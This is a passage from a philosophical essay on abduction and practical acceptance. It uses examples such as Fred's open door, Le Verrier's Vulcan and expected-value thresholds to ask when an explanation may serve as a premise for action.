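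This happens because an argument from a hypothesis to a fact that everyone already accepts doesn't rule anything out. Betz notes that a hypothesis with more implications starts with a lower score, and expects this effect to disappear when the analysis includes enough independent arguments. But the effect would then disappear because of those arguments, not because the hypothesis explains the evidence.

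In the childbed fever example, the corpse hypothesis is more robust than its rivals because they have further implications that Semmelweis didn't confirm, and any of these could turn out to be false and refute them. Robustness therefore measures how safe a position is from refutation by claims that are still in dispute. That safety is useful in a debate, and Betz mentions computer simulations suggesting that robust positions also tend to be closer to the truth. But he admits that the most robust position may be false, because nobody has thought of the true hypothesis or because the true hypothesis looked implausible at first.

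### From knowledge to action

Suppose a builder finds a thin crack in the wall above a family's beds. The wall has new plaster, and shrinking plaster is the simplest explanation. It is also easy to test, because a crack caused by shrinkage should soon stop growing. If the builder only wants to know why the wall cracked, it is sensible to start by accepting this explanation. The builder can fix a gauge across the crack and come back in a month. If the crack has widened, the builder will have learned that the explanation was wrong.

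The family needs to decide where to sleep during that month. If the builder reasons from "it's only the plaster" and leaves the wall unsupported, the family may not learn of a mistake until the wall falls on them. Lycan's Mother Nature would want people to find out when their theories are false, which is good advice if they can survive the discovery. Most climbers also want to get home safely, but Dawes's climber has only the goal of reaching the summit.

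Dawes doesn't discuss decisions like this one, but his definition covers them, because accepting a claim in his sense includes using it in practical reasoning wherever it applies. His argument for line (d) shows at most that people who want knowledge ought to rely on the best explanation when doing so helps them get it. That doesn't support relying on it in every practical decision. For example, leaving the wall unsupported isn't a good way to find out why it cracked.

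Dawes could point out that he asks people to accept a claim only in contexts where they can use it appropriately. But then he needs to say which uses are appropriate, and a builder who also has to protect a family can't work that out from the goal of knowledge. Dawes could also use the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it, which Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, applies to scientists. The builder could then accept the plaster explanation and still support the wall. This is sensible, but it gives up the part of Dawes's definition that was meant to help people act.

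Fleisher limits endorsement, the attitude he defends, to research. Researchers may endorse a theory because it is easy to test, because it comes with a useful analogy, such as chemists' picture of atoms as billiard balls, or because too few other people are working on it. These are good reasons to pursue a theory, but they are little or no evidence that it is true. He therefore says people should rely on their beliefs and credences, rather than their endorsements, when they bet, do engineering or advise on public policy.

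One of Fleisher's examples is the work of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when the consensus was that it was false, and whose research vindicated it. Fleisher thinks researchers in this position can reasonably endorse a theory that the evidence so far makes improbable. It doesn't follow that a family doctor at the time should have treated patients as if the theory were true.

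Fleisher's limit keeps research premises out of practical decisions but doesn't provide practical premises to replace them. The engineer designing a pumping station couldn't rely on credences alone, and had to take a flood of a certain height for granted. She needed acceptance in Bratman's sense, which allows a person to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The builder can likewise take it for granted that the foundations are moving when deciding whether to support the wall, and that the plaster is shrinking and the foundations are sound when deciding what to test first. Dawes's account doesn't allow this, because it requires people to use an accepted claim wherever it applies and not to accept claims that contradict each other.

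To support practical action, line (d) would have to mention the decision and the goals of the person making it. It might read:

- (d\*) A person may use the best available explanation as a premise in a particular decision if it is satisfactory, and if relying on it there serves the person's goals at least as well as any alternative. The alternatives include waiting for more evidence and choosing an option that doesn't depend on the explanation.

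This is only a permission, and it applies to one decision at a time. Lines (a) to (c), Lycan's preferences and Betz's count of coherent positions don't show that anyone has met the condition about goals. To meet it, a person must know something about what will happen if the explanation is false and have some idea how likely that is.

The baker, whose credence that the yeast is dead is 0.40, can meet the condition when placing the order. Suppose new yeast costs $10, and another day of bad bread would cost $300. Spending the $10 would avoid an expected loss of $120. Taking "the yeast is dead" as a premise leads to the same order, and with five minutes left the baker has no time to learn more, so the baker can safely rely on it.

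An hour later, a restaurant offers the baker a $200 profit on a large batch of bread for the next day, with a $400 penalty if the bread fails. The baker still hasn't had time to test the yeast. If dead yeast was the cause, the new yeast will fix the problem and the baker should take the deal. But suppose the bread will fail again if the cause was anything else. Then the deal has a 0.40 chance of earning $200 and a 0.60 chance of losing $400, for an expected loss of $160, so the baker should turn it down.

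Dead yeast explains the bad bread as well as it did an hour earlier. The baker thought of replacing the yeast because dead yeast was the best explanation, but the order was justified because yeast costs much less than bad bread.

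## Can a hypothesis guide action while we remain ignorant of its truth?

A baker who merely suspects that the yeast is dead already has a reason to test it. For Peirce, finding a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact gives people this much and no more. He set out the reasoning in a 1903 lecture at Harvard, in three lines:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
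3. So "there is reason to suspect that A is true".

In *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, the logician John Woods reports that Peirce also considered abduction a kind of guessing for which people have an instinct. Peirce held that abduction gives them no grounds for believing a hypothesis, and that the hypothesis should be tested.

Woods adds that a reason to suspect something isn't even evidence for it. That seems too strong. If bad bread would be surprising with live yeast but expected with dead yeast, then bad bread makes it more probable that the yeast is dead. But the increase in probability may be tiny, so Peirce can still be right that it doesn't justify belief.

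### Fred and the open door

Woods's main example is Fred, a court clerk in northern Alberta who gets home at five o'clock one December day and finds his back door wide open. He leaves by that door at 6:30 every morning to go to the gym, and he has never failed to shut it. Four explanations occur to him:

- He forgot to shut the door that morning.
- His wife, Kate, came home early and is hanging out laundry. But she never gets home before six, and if she had come home sick she would hardly be doing the laundry.
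- Their son Pete is paying a surprise visit. Pete is notorious for leaving doors open, but he is in the middle of final exams in another province and would have called first.
- Burglars broke in, and were in too much of a hurry to shut the door when they left.

Any of these would make the open door a matter of course, so by Peirce's schema Fred has reason to suspect each of the four. What he knows counts against the first three more than against the fourth. The lack of earlier break-ins at the house is only weak evidence against a burglary, because in a quiet neighborhood most burglary victims have never been burgled before.

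Fred calls 911 within about a minute. He stays out of the house and calls Kate to tell her not to go in until the police have checked it. It turns out that thieves got in by cutting the glass out of a small basement window. If the police had found no sign of a break-in and nothing had been missing, Woods says, Fred and Kate could reasonably have gone back to suspecting that he forgot the door.

When Fred picked up the phone, he still didn't know why the door was open. Woods therefore calls a successful abduction "ignorance-preserving yet action-motivating". It gives people a reason to act even though they still lack the answer they wanted. By comparison, a valid deduction preserves truth, and a strong induction makes its conclusion more likely.

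### Peirce on belief and vital matters

Peirce might not have approved of using a hypothesis in this way. Before his 1898 lectures in Cambridge, Massachusetts, William James asked him to say more about vitally important topics. Peirce answered that reasoning is a poor guide in vital matters, where people should trust instinct and sentiment. He also said that belief has no place in science. Hookway (2000), in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, quotes his definition of full belief as "willingness to act upon the proposition in vital crises". Willingness to act on it only in fairly unimportant affairs is opinion. Scientists, as scientists, need neither belief nor opinion, because they just add the proposition to the premises they propose to use and are glad to be rid of it if it turns out to be false.

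Finding that there may be burglars in the house is about as close to a vital crisis as most people come. If Fred is willing to act on "there is a burglar" in that situation, Peirce's definition implies that he fully believes it, though his abduction gave him no grounds for doing so.

Some scholars dismiss the 1898 remarks as a jab at James, but Gava, in *Peirce on vital matters and the scientific method*, points out that Peirce made similar claims elsewhere. On Gava's reading, people face a vital crisis when the stakes are high and they must decide soon but are unsure which belief to act on. It would be unwise to begin a scientific inquiry then, because science corrects its mistakes only in the long run. Instincts are more reliable in the short run because experience has been correcting them for a very long time. Peirce did allow people to use theory in minor practical affairs, where a mistake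 does little harm.

In the lectures, Peirce says that practical people can regard a scientific claim differently once it has held up for a long time, because it "no longer rests upon mere retroduction" (another of his names for abduction) but has inductive support. This suggests that a hypothesis supported only by abduction isn't ready for important practical uses.

But Peirce didn't think people had to wait for the tests to finish before acting. Hookway notes that Peirce often allowed people to act on a claim they hope is true but don't believe. Hookway also imagines someone whose best chance of escaping a deadly danger is to rely on a scientific claim. Once safe, that person could still welcome the claim's refutation, which would be harder for a microbiologist who had invested his life savings in it.

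Fred's caution may even be what Peirce's instincts would recommend. Fred sees the door at 5:04 and starts to call at 5:05, which, as Woods says, leaves no time to put four hypotheses into words and compare them. Most of his reasoning must have been unconscious. In his lectures, Peirce warns against staking something important on an untested hypothesis as though it were established, but that warning hardly counts against staying out of a house when the back door is unexpectedly open.

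### From a question to a conjecture

Woods and the logician Dov Gabbay developed Peirce's three lines into a longer schema in a 2005 book, *The Reach of Abduction*. They think of abduction as a response to a particular kind of ignorance, in which someone wants to know something and can't work it out from what they know. As Woods (2007), in *Ignorance and Semantic Tableaux*, explains, such a person can learn more or give up. Abduction is a third option, which leaves the question unanswered but still provides a basis for action. Applied to Fred, the Gabbay–Woods schema runs roughly like this:

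1. The open door raises a question that Fred wants to answer.
2. What he knows doesn't answer it.
3. What he could easily find out in time doesn't answer it either.
4. The hypothesis H, that burglars broke in, isn't among the things he knows.
5. Nor is it among the things he could easily find out.
6. H doesn't answer the question by itself.
7. Adding H to what he knows doesn't answer it, because H is only a guess.
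8. But if H were true, H and what he knows would together answer it.
9. H meets certain further conditions.
10. So Fred is justified in conjecturing H. Gabbay and Woods write this as C(H).
11. So he goes on to do something with H.

Line 3 is there because some ignorance is easy to cure. If you can't remember whether "accommodate" has one m or two, you should look in a dictionary. Fred can call Kate to find out whether she came home early, but he can't make a similar call to find out whether burglars have been in.

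Line 8 corresponds to Peirce's second line. Woods thinks the most common formal models of abduction go wrong here. They add H to what a person knows, derive the surprising fact, and conclude H. This hides the fact that H would answer the question only if it were true.

The weak point is line 9. Without it, Fred might equally well conjecture that a bear had opened the door, since that would also answer his question if it were true. In 2007 Woods called specifying the conditions in line 9 perhaps the hardest open problem in the logic of abduction, and was inclined to require that a hypothesis be relevant and plausible. In the later chapter he drops plausibility, because some of the most important conjectures in science were utterly implausible. That may be right for physicists, who can spend years on a strange idea, but Fred needs some way to exclude conjectures like the bear.

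### What happens at the last line?

Line 11 is supposed to take Fred from conjecturing to acting, but Gabbay and Woods don't always describe it the same way. *Abductive inference within a pragmatic framework* (Chiffi and Pietarinen, 2020) quotes a passage from the 2005 book in which the person asserts H "in a way that reflects its conjectural origins". Fred does this if he tells the 911 operator that he thinks someone may have broken in. In his chapter, Woods describes this last line as a decision to put H to whatever test suits the subject. Fred does this too, by getting the police to look around the house. But in the 2007 paper, Woods describes it as a decision to release H provisionally for use as a premise.

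If Fred offers a guess as a guess, he commits himself to very little, and he can test a hypothesis that he merely suspects. He accepts H in Cohen's or Bratman's sense only when he uses it as a premise, and then he could do himself real harm if H is false. Woods recognizes part of this difference when he calls abduction "partial" if scientists hold a conjecture back for testing and "full" if people then use it as a premise. But the first ten lines are the same in both cases, so they can't show when a person may go from one to the other.

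Woods gives a criminal conviction as his example of a full abduction with serious consequences. Jurors rely mostly on strangers' testimony, so they seldom know that the defendant is guilty, but when they convict, the judge passes sentence. They may convict even when another reasonable explanation remains. In 1978, a US appeals court held that prosecutors "need not exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence". Woods infers that juries usually convict on an abduction that doesn't justify believing the defendant guilty. He finds this hard to reconcile with the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and he doesn't try to resolve the conflict.

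The puzzle may be less severe than Woods thinks. He allows that people can have independent evidence for a hypothesis they arrive at by abduction, and a juror with enough of that evidence can be justified in believing that the defendant is guilty. If the jurors have only the best story anyone has told them, they should probably acquit.

### Neptune and Vulcan

A good abduction can lead to a false hypothesis, as Woods shows with two episodes from astronomy. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each inferred that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off the path that Newton's laws predicted, and calculated where the planet should be. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune.

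Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. Its closest point to the sun was shifting by an extra 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859, Le Verrier used the method that had worked for Uranus and inferred another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades without a confirmed sighting. In 1915, Einstein published the general theory of relativity, which accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

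Woods considers the two abductions equally good. If anything, Le Verrier had a stronger case for Vulcan, because by then the method had already found Neptune. The Vulcan abduction failed because of its background assumptions. Le Verrier took Newton's laws for granted both times, and they aren't quite accurate close to the sun.

Both hypotheses were worth acting on when searching for the planets, since they gave astronomers a good idea of where to point their telescopes and a wasted night did little harm. But anyone who had used Vulcan's gravity to calculate a comet's path would have gotten the wrong answer, and could not have foreseen the error by judging the quality of the abduction.

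### Does abduction ever provide knowledge?

Goddu (2005), in a review of *The Reach of Abduction*, complains that Gabbay and Woods stipulate, without argument, that abduction preserves ignorance. They then use the stipulation to exclude inferences that others call abductions, including inferences to the best explanation in which the evidence is decisive.

Woods replies that they were trying to explain the concept, not stipulate it, but he concedes that abduction doesn't always preserve ignorance. Suppose Fred wants to know only whether he has a minimally satisfactory reason to conjecture a burglary. If his abduction succeeds, he learns that he does. Woods therefore claims only that abduction *typically* leaves people without the knowledge they wanted. This barely weakens his position, because someone who finds a door open usually wants to know why.

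Goddu's own example of an open door is harder for the schema to handle. He imagines finding his office open on a weekend and wondering if he forgot to lock it, someone broke in, or the cleaners left it open. It might never occur to him that the maintenance staff did it. This is the problem of the bad lot again, and none of the eleven lines would reveal the mistake. Fred's list is no more complete, but he is better placed because he calls the police and waits outside. If the real cause was a faulty latch, he has only troubled the police unnecessarily and stood in the cold for a while.

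In *The Eco-Cognitive Model of Abduction (EC-Model)*, Magnani (2015) goes further than Goddu and argues that abduction can add to what people know even when they don't test the result. Magnani's main example is perception, which Peirce thought blends gradually into abduction. In perception, a single hypothesis comes to mind at once and needs no further checking. When Fred sees that the door is open, he knows that it is. Magnani also mentions mathematical axioms, which are fairly free from empirical testing, and moral judgments, which guide behavior as soon as people make them.

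Perception is the most persuasive of these examples, but only for people who agree with Peirce that seeing is a kind of guessing. The moral judgments show that a claim can guide action immediately, but that doesn't make the claim knowledge. Fred's guess about why the door is open is very different from seeing that it is open, because he has several possible explanations and someone has to go and check. Chiffi and Pietarinen take the more moderate view that abduction can increase the support for a hypothesis without providing knowledge. This fits Fred, who has better reason to suspect burglars after seeing the door than he had that morning.

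### Justifying the conjecture

Even if abduction doesn't justify Fred in claiming to know that burglars broke in, it may justify him in *doing* certain things. Chiffi and Pietarinen rewrite the Gabbay–Woods schema to reflect this, separating what a claim means from what a speaker does with it. Fred would need conclusive evidence to be justified in asserting that burglars broke in, but only a "scintilla of evidence", a legal term for weak, indirect evidence, to be justified in offering it as a hypothesis. A conjecture falls between the two, as a hypothesis that has met the schema's other conditions and deserves further investigation.

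The main change is to line 8. Gabbay and Woods ask what would follow if H were true, while Chiffi and Pietarinen ask what would follow if H were a justified hypothesis, which it can be even if false. At the end, the person is justified in conjecturing H and can plausibly assert it as a conjecture. Chiffi and Pietarinen emphasize that this justifies acts, including preparing to test the hypothesis, but not knowledge. That seems right for Le Verrier, who made no mistake in conjecturing that Vulcan existed and urging people to look for it.

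But the standard for a hypothesis is very low. In one formal version, each hypothesis has a plausibility value from 0 to 1, and any value above 0 justifies it. Fred can then be justified in hypothesizing that burglars broke in and also in hypothesizing that they didn't. This is harmless while he is looking for the answer, since one visit from the police will test both, but it doesn't help him choose which one to use as a premise.

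To be justified in a conjecture, a person must also satisfy line 9, where Chiffi and Pietarinen use three values from Peirce. The first two concern the importance of chance and of continuity in nature. The third is "uberty", or fruitfulness, which a hypothesis has when it leads people to new ideas. Peirce thought that reasoning becomes less secure as it becomes more fruitful. A scientist may accept less security in return for new ideas, but someone deciding whether to walk into a dark house would prefer security.

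### Practical abduction

According to a passage that Magnani quotes from Gabbay and Woods, people who reason abductively accept something that lacks epistemic virtue because it has "virtue of another kind". Shaffer (2022), in *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, has a definite proposal about what the other virtue might be. Shaffer starts from the work of the philosopher Tomis Kapitan, who concluded that Peirce had muddled several kinds of reasoning together, and separates them into three stages:

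| Stage | What people conclude | What attitude they should have |
|---|---|---|
| Modal abduction | These hypotheses could explain the fact, given what we know | Belief that each is possible |
| Practical abduction | Anyone who wants an explanation should examine these few further | Acceptance, for practical reasons |
| Inference to the best explanation | This hypothesis is probably true | Full or partial belief |

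In the middle stage, people choose the hypotheses that are most economical to investigate, meaning those whose usefulness reaches some threshold. They accept these hypotheses voluntarily and without committing to their truth. Shaffer thinks this is a distinct form of inference whose conclusion is advice.

This approach leads from possible explanations to a recommendation without requiring belief, but it only recommends which hypotheses to investigate. Fred also has to consider his safety, as Dawes's critics could also point out. The easiest way for him to find out why the door is open is to walk in and look, which is a bad idea because there may be a burglar inside.

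Shaffer's account could be extended so that people rank hypotheses by everything they care about. Fred would then put the burglary first even if he thought it less likely than a forgotten door, because he most needs to prepare for it. But that would justify taking precautions against burglars, not reasoning as if a burglary had happened. Practical abduction can also recommend several hypotheses at once. Fred can investigate a burglary and a forgotten door on the same evening, but he can't use both explanations as premises in one plan.

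### What does Fred act on?

Fred's premise for calling the police might be that there is a burglar in the house, or only that there may be one. Woods says that the abduction gives Fred a reasoned basis for action, but doesn't say which premise Fred uses.

The details of the story favor "there may be one". The open door would be a matter of course if burglars had run off without shutting it. If Fred treated that explanation as settled, he could conclude that they had left and that it was safe to go in. He stays outside because one of them might still be there, a possibility the explanation leaves open but doesn't imply. So the best explanation makes Fred think of burglars, but it isn't his premise for staying out of the house.

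He would also be right to call if he thought it somewhat more likely that he had forgotten the door, since an unnecessary call would do him far less harm than walking in on a burglar. Burglary would then no longer be his best explanation, and he would have no reason to accept it as a premise.

With the weaker premise, Fred satisfies the knowledge norm, as the engineer did. Peirce's definition of belief poses no problem for him either, because he can fully believe that there may be a burglar in the house without waiting for the police to investigate.

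The stronger premise becomes useful after Fred has decided to stay out. While choosing where to wait, he may think, "The burglar will come out the back, so I should stand in the street." For a few minutes he takes a burglar for granted, as the engineer took a flood for granted when deciding where to put the control panel. The danger justifies this, and would do so even if a burglar were a poor explanation of the open door.

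Some decisions do require the stronger premise. A reason to suspect a burglary is enough for calling the police, but Fred would have needed more to order a new television before anyone had looked inside, because he would have been relying on the claim that burglars had taken the old one.

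## How do the stakes limit what may be taken as a premise?

If Fred is wrong about the burglary, he loses little by calling the police, but he loses the price of a television by ordering a new one. A short calculation shows how confident he must be to justify each act.

### The threshold

Suppose that acting on a claim, compared with not acting, gains a person B if the claim is true and loses them L if it is false. If their credence in the claim is c, the expected gain is cB and the expected loss is (1 − c)L. Acting is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

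cB > (1 − c)L, or equivalently c > L/(B + L).

The threshold is 0.5 when the possible gain and loss are equal, and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain. If the householder chooses the mice-only pest contract, they save $20 if the animal is a mouse and lose $80 if it isn't, so the threshold is 0.8.

"Not acting" has to mean the best thing the person could do instead. The engineer gives a flood a credence of 0.25. Compared with the standard design, building on higher ground saves $1,650,000 if there is a flood and wastes $350,000 if there isn't. The threshold is 0.175, so "there will be a flood" looks like a safe premise. But compared with raising the equipment, building on higher ground saves $150,000 if there is a flood and wastes $150,000 if there isn't. The threshold is then 0.5, which is above the engineer's credence, so the premise isn't safe.

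Fred can find his own thresholds by putting numbers on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose he has narrowed the explanations to two. Either there is a burglar in the house, or he left the door open himself.

| | A burglar is inside | Fred left the door open |
|---|---|---|
| Call the police | Costs 1 | Costs 1 |
| Walk in | Costs 100 | Costs 0 |

Calling saves Fred 99 if there is a burglar and loses him 1 if there isn't. To act on "there is a burglar", he needs a credence above 1/(99 + 1), or 0.01. To act on "I left it open" and walk in, he needs a credence above 0.99, because he gains 1 if he is right and loses 99 if he is wrong.

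Now suppose that Fred's credence is 0.3 in the burglar and 0.7 in the forgotten door, which is well short of the 0.99 he needs to walk in. Calling has a loss of 1, and walking in has an expected loss of 30, so Fred should call, even though that means acting on the less probable explanation. If he had reasoned from the more probable one, he would have walked in.

The threshold L/(B + L) is for acting, not for believing. Ross and Schroeder discuss a view on which believing a claim means having a credence in it above a threshold that varies with practical circumstances. If that threshold were L/(B + L), Fred's credence of 0.3 would be enough for him to believe there was a burglar, but his credence of 0.7 would not be enough for him to believe he had left the door open, which is absurd.

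The formula also explains the lottery example that Hawthorne and Stanley used to support the knowledge norm. Selling the ticket for a cent gains the holder one cent if it loses and costs them $4,999.99 if it wins. The threshold for taking it as a premise that the ticket will lose is therefore 0.999998, and the holder's credence is only 0.9999.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi

In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether scientists need thresholds like these, which would seem to make ethics part of their work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumed that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence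 that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level, which sets how often they are willing to be wrong. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

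Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, turned this argument around. If accepting a hypothesis requires weighing how harmful a mistake would be, then scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses, because they can't know how harmful it will be. For example, a scientist deciding whether to accept that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus can't know whether someone will want it for children or for pet monkeys.

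Suppose the evidence gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.995, and the threshold for accepting it is 0.9999 for a child and 0.95 for a monkey. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor gets the wrong advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet does. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should either judge each use separately or report the probability and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

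Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that determining that the probability is 0.995 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.995, so the scientist has to make a value judgment after all. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. But he considered Rudner's objection a serious difficulty for his view, and admitted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities.

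Jeffrey's reply works for someone acting alone. Fred can have a credence of 0.3 without first accepting the claim "my credence is 0.3". The reply is less convincing for a scientist who writes "0.995" in a report, because the doctor will use that number as a premise, and a child could be harmed if the number came from a careless test.

In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, Isaac Levi defended both the claim that scientists accept hypotheses, which Jeffrey had rejected, and the claim that they can do so without consulting their own values and preferences, which Rudner had rejected. Audi reports that Levi agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a minimum probability but denied that the investigator's values have to determine it. Levi left open whether the rules of scientific inference would give every investigator the same minimum.

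On one reading, B is the value of accepting a truth and L is the harm of accepting an error, where the only aim is to get things right. The threshold would then be the same whether the vaccine was for children or monkeys, and it would be of little use to the doctor. Audi writes that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." In his version of the drug example, a scientist accepts that a drug isn't toxic but still opposes putting it into general use until there is more evidence. The same scientist might take the drug if their own life depended on it.

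Levi's view may preserve a role for acceptance in science, but it doesn't settle whether Fred should go into the house. To decide that, he still has to consider how bad a mistake would be.

### Are credences enough?

Jeffrey's argument about scientists is also a problem for anyone who wants to accept a claim without believing it. A person who has credences and knows the costs can compare the options directly, so adding a premise would either leave their choice unchanged or make it worse. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that people are really choosing an act, even when it is the act they would choose if they knew the hypothesis was true.

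Acts, unlike credences, don't come in degrees, but that doesn't show that people need premises. As Jeffrey says, a skater can't arrange to fall only part of the way through the ice. But suppose she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that she would gain as much from an afternoon's skating as she would lose from a soaking. She should skate, and she can do so while still thinking that she has a one in five chance of getting wet.

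A better answer is that people, like the engineer designing her pumping station, can't do all the calculations. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Someone who takes seven of the answers for granted has only eight left to consider.

Philosophers disagree about which attitude simplifies reasoning in this way. According to *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, a popular explanation is that outright beliefs let people disregard small chances of error, but this creates a puzzle when combined with other common assumptions about belief. *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) argues, against Ross and Schroeder, that the appeal to beliefs doesn't work. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* discusses Alexander Dinges's view that the case for high credences is just as strong, because they also dispose people to treat a claim as true.

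Simplified reasoning may not be easier. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* describes Julia Staffel's argument that one simplified method of updating credences is as hard to compute as the exact method, and proposes a version that is easier to compute.

The householder's credence that there is a mouse is only 0.6. Without a belief or a high credence to rely on, the householder has to simplify deliberately.

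Simplifying is safe if it doesn't change the choice, but checking this by doing the full calculation would defeat the purpose. A rough comparison with the threshold is often enough. Fred doesn't need to know whether his credence in the burglar hypothesis is 0.2 or 0.4, because both are far above 0.01. The householder should be more careful with a credence near 0.8.

People also have to make decisions together. If Fred's credence in the burglar is 0.3 and Kate's is 0.1, both are above 0.01, so they can agree to treat the house as burgled and plan their evening on that basis without settling on a single credence.

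Lennertz (2022) describes a harder case in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*. You have lost your keys and think there is a 1 to 5 percent chance they are in your office, but your partner won't help you look unless you accept that the chance is 25 percent. If you need the help, it seems reasonable to agree, but it wouldn't be reasonable to use that figure when betting with someone else on where the keys are.

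Planning also requires acceptance, because plans are hard to carry out if their premises keep changing. Lennertz discusses an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which your elderly mother will move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city. One day you think she would be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, with no new evidence, you think she would be happier with your sister, so you refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have left you one ticket better off.

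Moss thinks that changing your mind like this can be rational. Lennertz agrees that some changes are fine, but thinks that people who switch constantly become too divided to deliberate or act. They can avoid this by accepting one answer until there is a reason to reconsider it.

### When there is no exact credence

Jeffrey's method needs probabilities, and people often have only a vague idea of them. Sometimes this doesn't matter. If you think the chance of rain is somewhere between 10 and 80 percent and you are wearing a $3,000 suede coat, you should take an umbrella, because any chance in that range is high enough. But suppose the householder's credence in the mouse is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The threshold of 0.8 falls inside this range, so the householder can't use the calculation to choose a contract.

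Moss's solution is that people "identify with" a precise credence when they act. Lennertz argues that this is acceptance in Bratman's and Cohen's sense. The householder might accept that the probability of a mouse is 0.7, and buy the contract that covers any animal, without believing that 0.7 is the right figure. Lennertz proposes a general rule that people may act in accordance with what they rationally accept, and not otherwise. The accepted figure should usually fall within the person's range, but a hiker whose weather models put the chance of rain between 51.073 and 54.924 percent can accept 50 percent to make the arithmetic easier, if the difference won't matter.

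This partly supports Rudner. Even someone who follows Jeffrey and acts only on probabilities may have to accept a claim about what the probability is.

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) uses an example to illustrate the difference between believing and accepting a probability. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She also knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't worked out which, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. But she doesn't believe that the probability on her evidence is 0.5, because her evidence already settles the answer. She can still accept 0.5 as the probability when deciding what to do.

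Amy could find the answer in a minute. The last digits of the powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, so this number ends in 1 and the package has arrived. When a question is this easy to settle, it is usually better to settle it than to accept an answer as a premise.

Lennertz's rule leaves the householder a lot of freedom, because someone who wants the cheaper contract can accept 0.85 and buy it. One way to limit this freedom is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose whatever makes the largest risk as small as possible. Jeffrey thought the rule was too cautious as a general policy but sensible under some conditions, though nobody had said which ones.

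A vague credence and a serious possible loss seem to be conditions of that kind. The householder could plan using a credence of 0.5, the low end of the range, and buy the contract that covers any animal, without going as far as minimax.

In *Belief and contextual acceptance*, Cresto (2010) develops a model in which people deliberately shift their credences to change what they accept in a context. That would be risky for the householder, because checking a credence against the threshold no longer protects them if they can raise the credence just to pass the check.

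People sometimes need to accept premises, even if they have credences. But when someone can do the calculation and the result conflicts with the premise, they should follow the calculation.

### Relying on several premises at once

Most plans depend on more than one claim. Suppose a hiker is considering a route that she can finish only if ten things are true, for example that the footbridge is standing, the hut is open and the spring hasn't dried up. Her credence in each is 0.95, and they are independent. Finishing is worth 10 to her and getting stuck is worth −30, so the route is worth trying only if her credence that she'll finish is above 0.75.

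The probability of each claim on its own is well above that. But the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so she shouldn't go. With twenty such claims, the probability is about 0.36, and she would probably get stuck. To have a credence of 0.95 in the whole route, she would need a credence of about 0.995 in each of the ten claims.

The answer changes if the claims aren't independent. If the only thing that could have gone wrong was one storm that would have ruined everything, the ten claims are all true or all false together, and the probability that they are all true is 0.95. If no two of them could be false at once, that probability is 0.50.

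This is a problem for Cohen's rule that people who accept some claims also accept whatever follows from them. If the hiker accepts each of the ten claims because its probability is above the threshold, the rule commits her to accepting that all ten are true, even though the probability of that is below the threshold. With a higher threshold, it only takes more claims for the same problem to arise. Audi notes that people who accept every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 will accept that each ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery will lose, although one of them has to win.

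The rule is hard to give up completely. If a critic shows that the claims in a book together imply something ridiculous, the author can't simply answer that she accepts the claims but not the implication. But a similar rule for belief would have even worse results for the historian with the long book. In a version of the case that Dellsén takes from David Christensen, she also believes that an error-free book would win a lucrative prize and that she would spend the money on a sports car. The rule would then require her to expect to be driving one soon.

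*Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance* studies such rules formally and finds that it is very restrictive to require that everything that follows from accepted claims also be accepted.

Someone who has to act does best to keep making deductions but check the result against the threshold for the act. The hiker can accept that the footbridge is standing when deciding whether to pack a rope, and that the hut is open when deciding whether to pack a tent. Before setting out, she needs to consider the probability that everything she is relying on is true. She can therefore accept each claim for a particular decision without accepting all ten for the trip.

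### Conditions for accepting a premise

Someone who wants to use a claim they don't believe should first say what they will use it for. Pinto (2002), in *Reasons*, imagines hearing from friends in casual conversation that Smith is a scoundrel. That may be enough to leave Smith out of a fishing trip, but it isn't enough to fire him.

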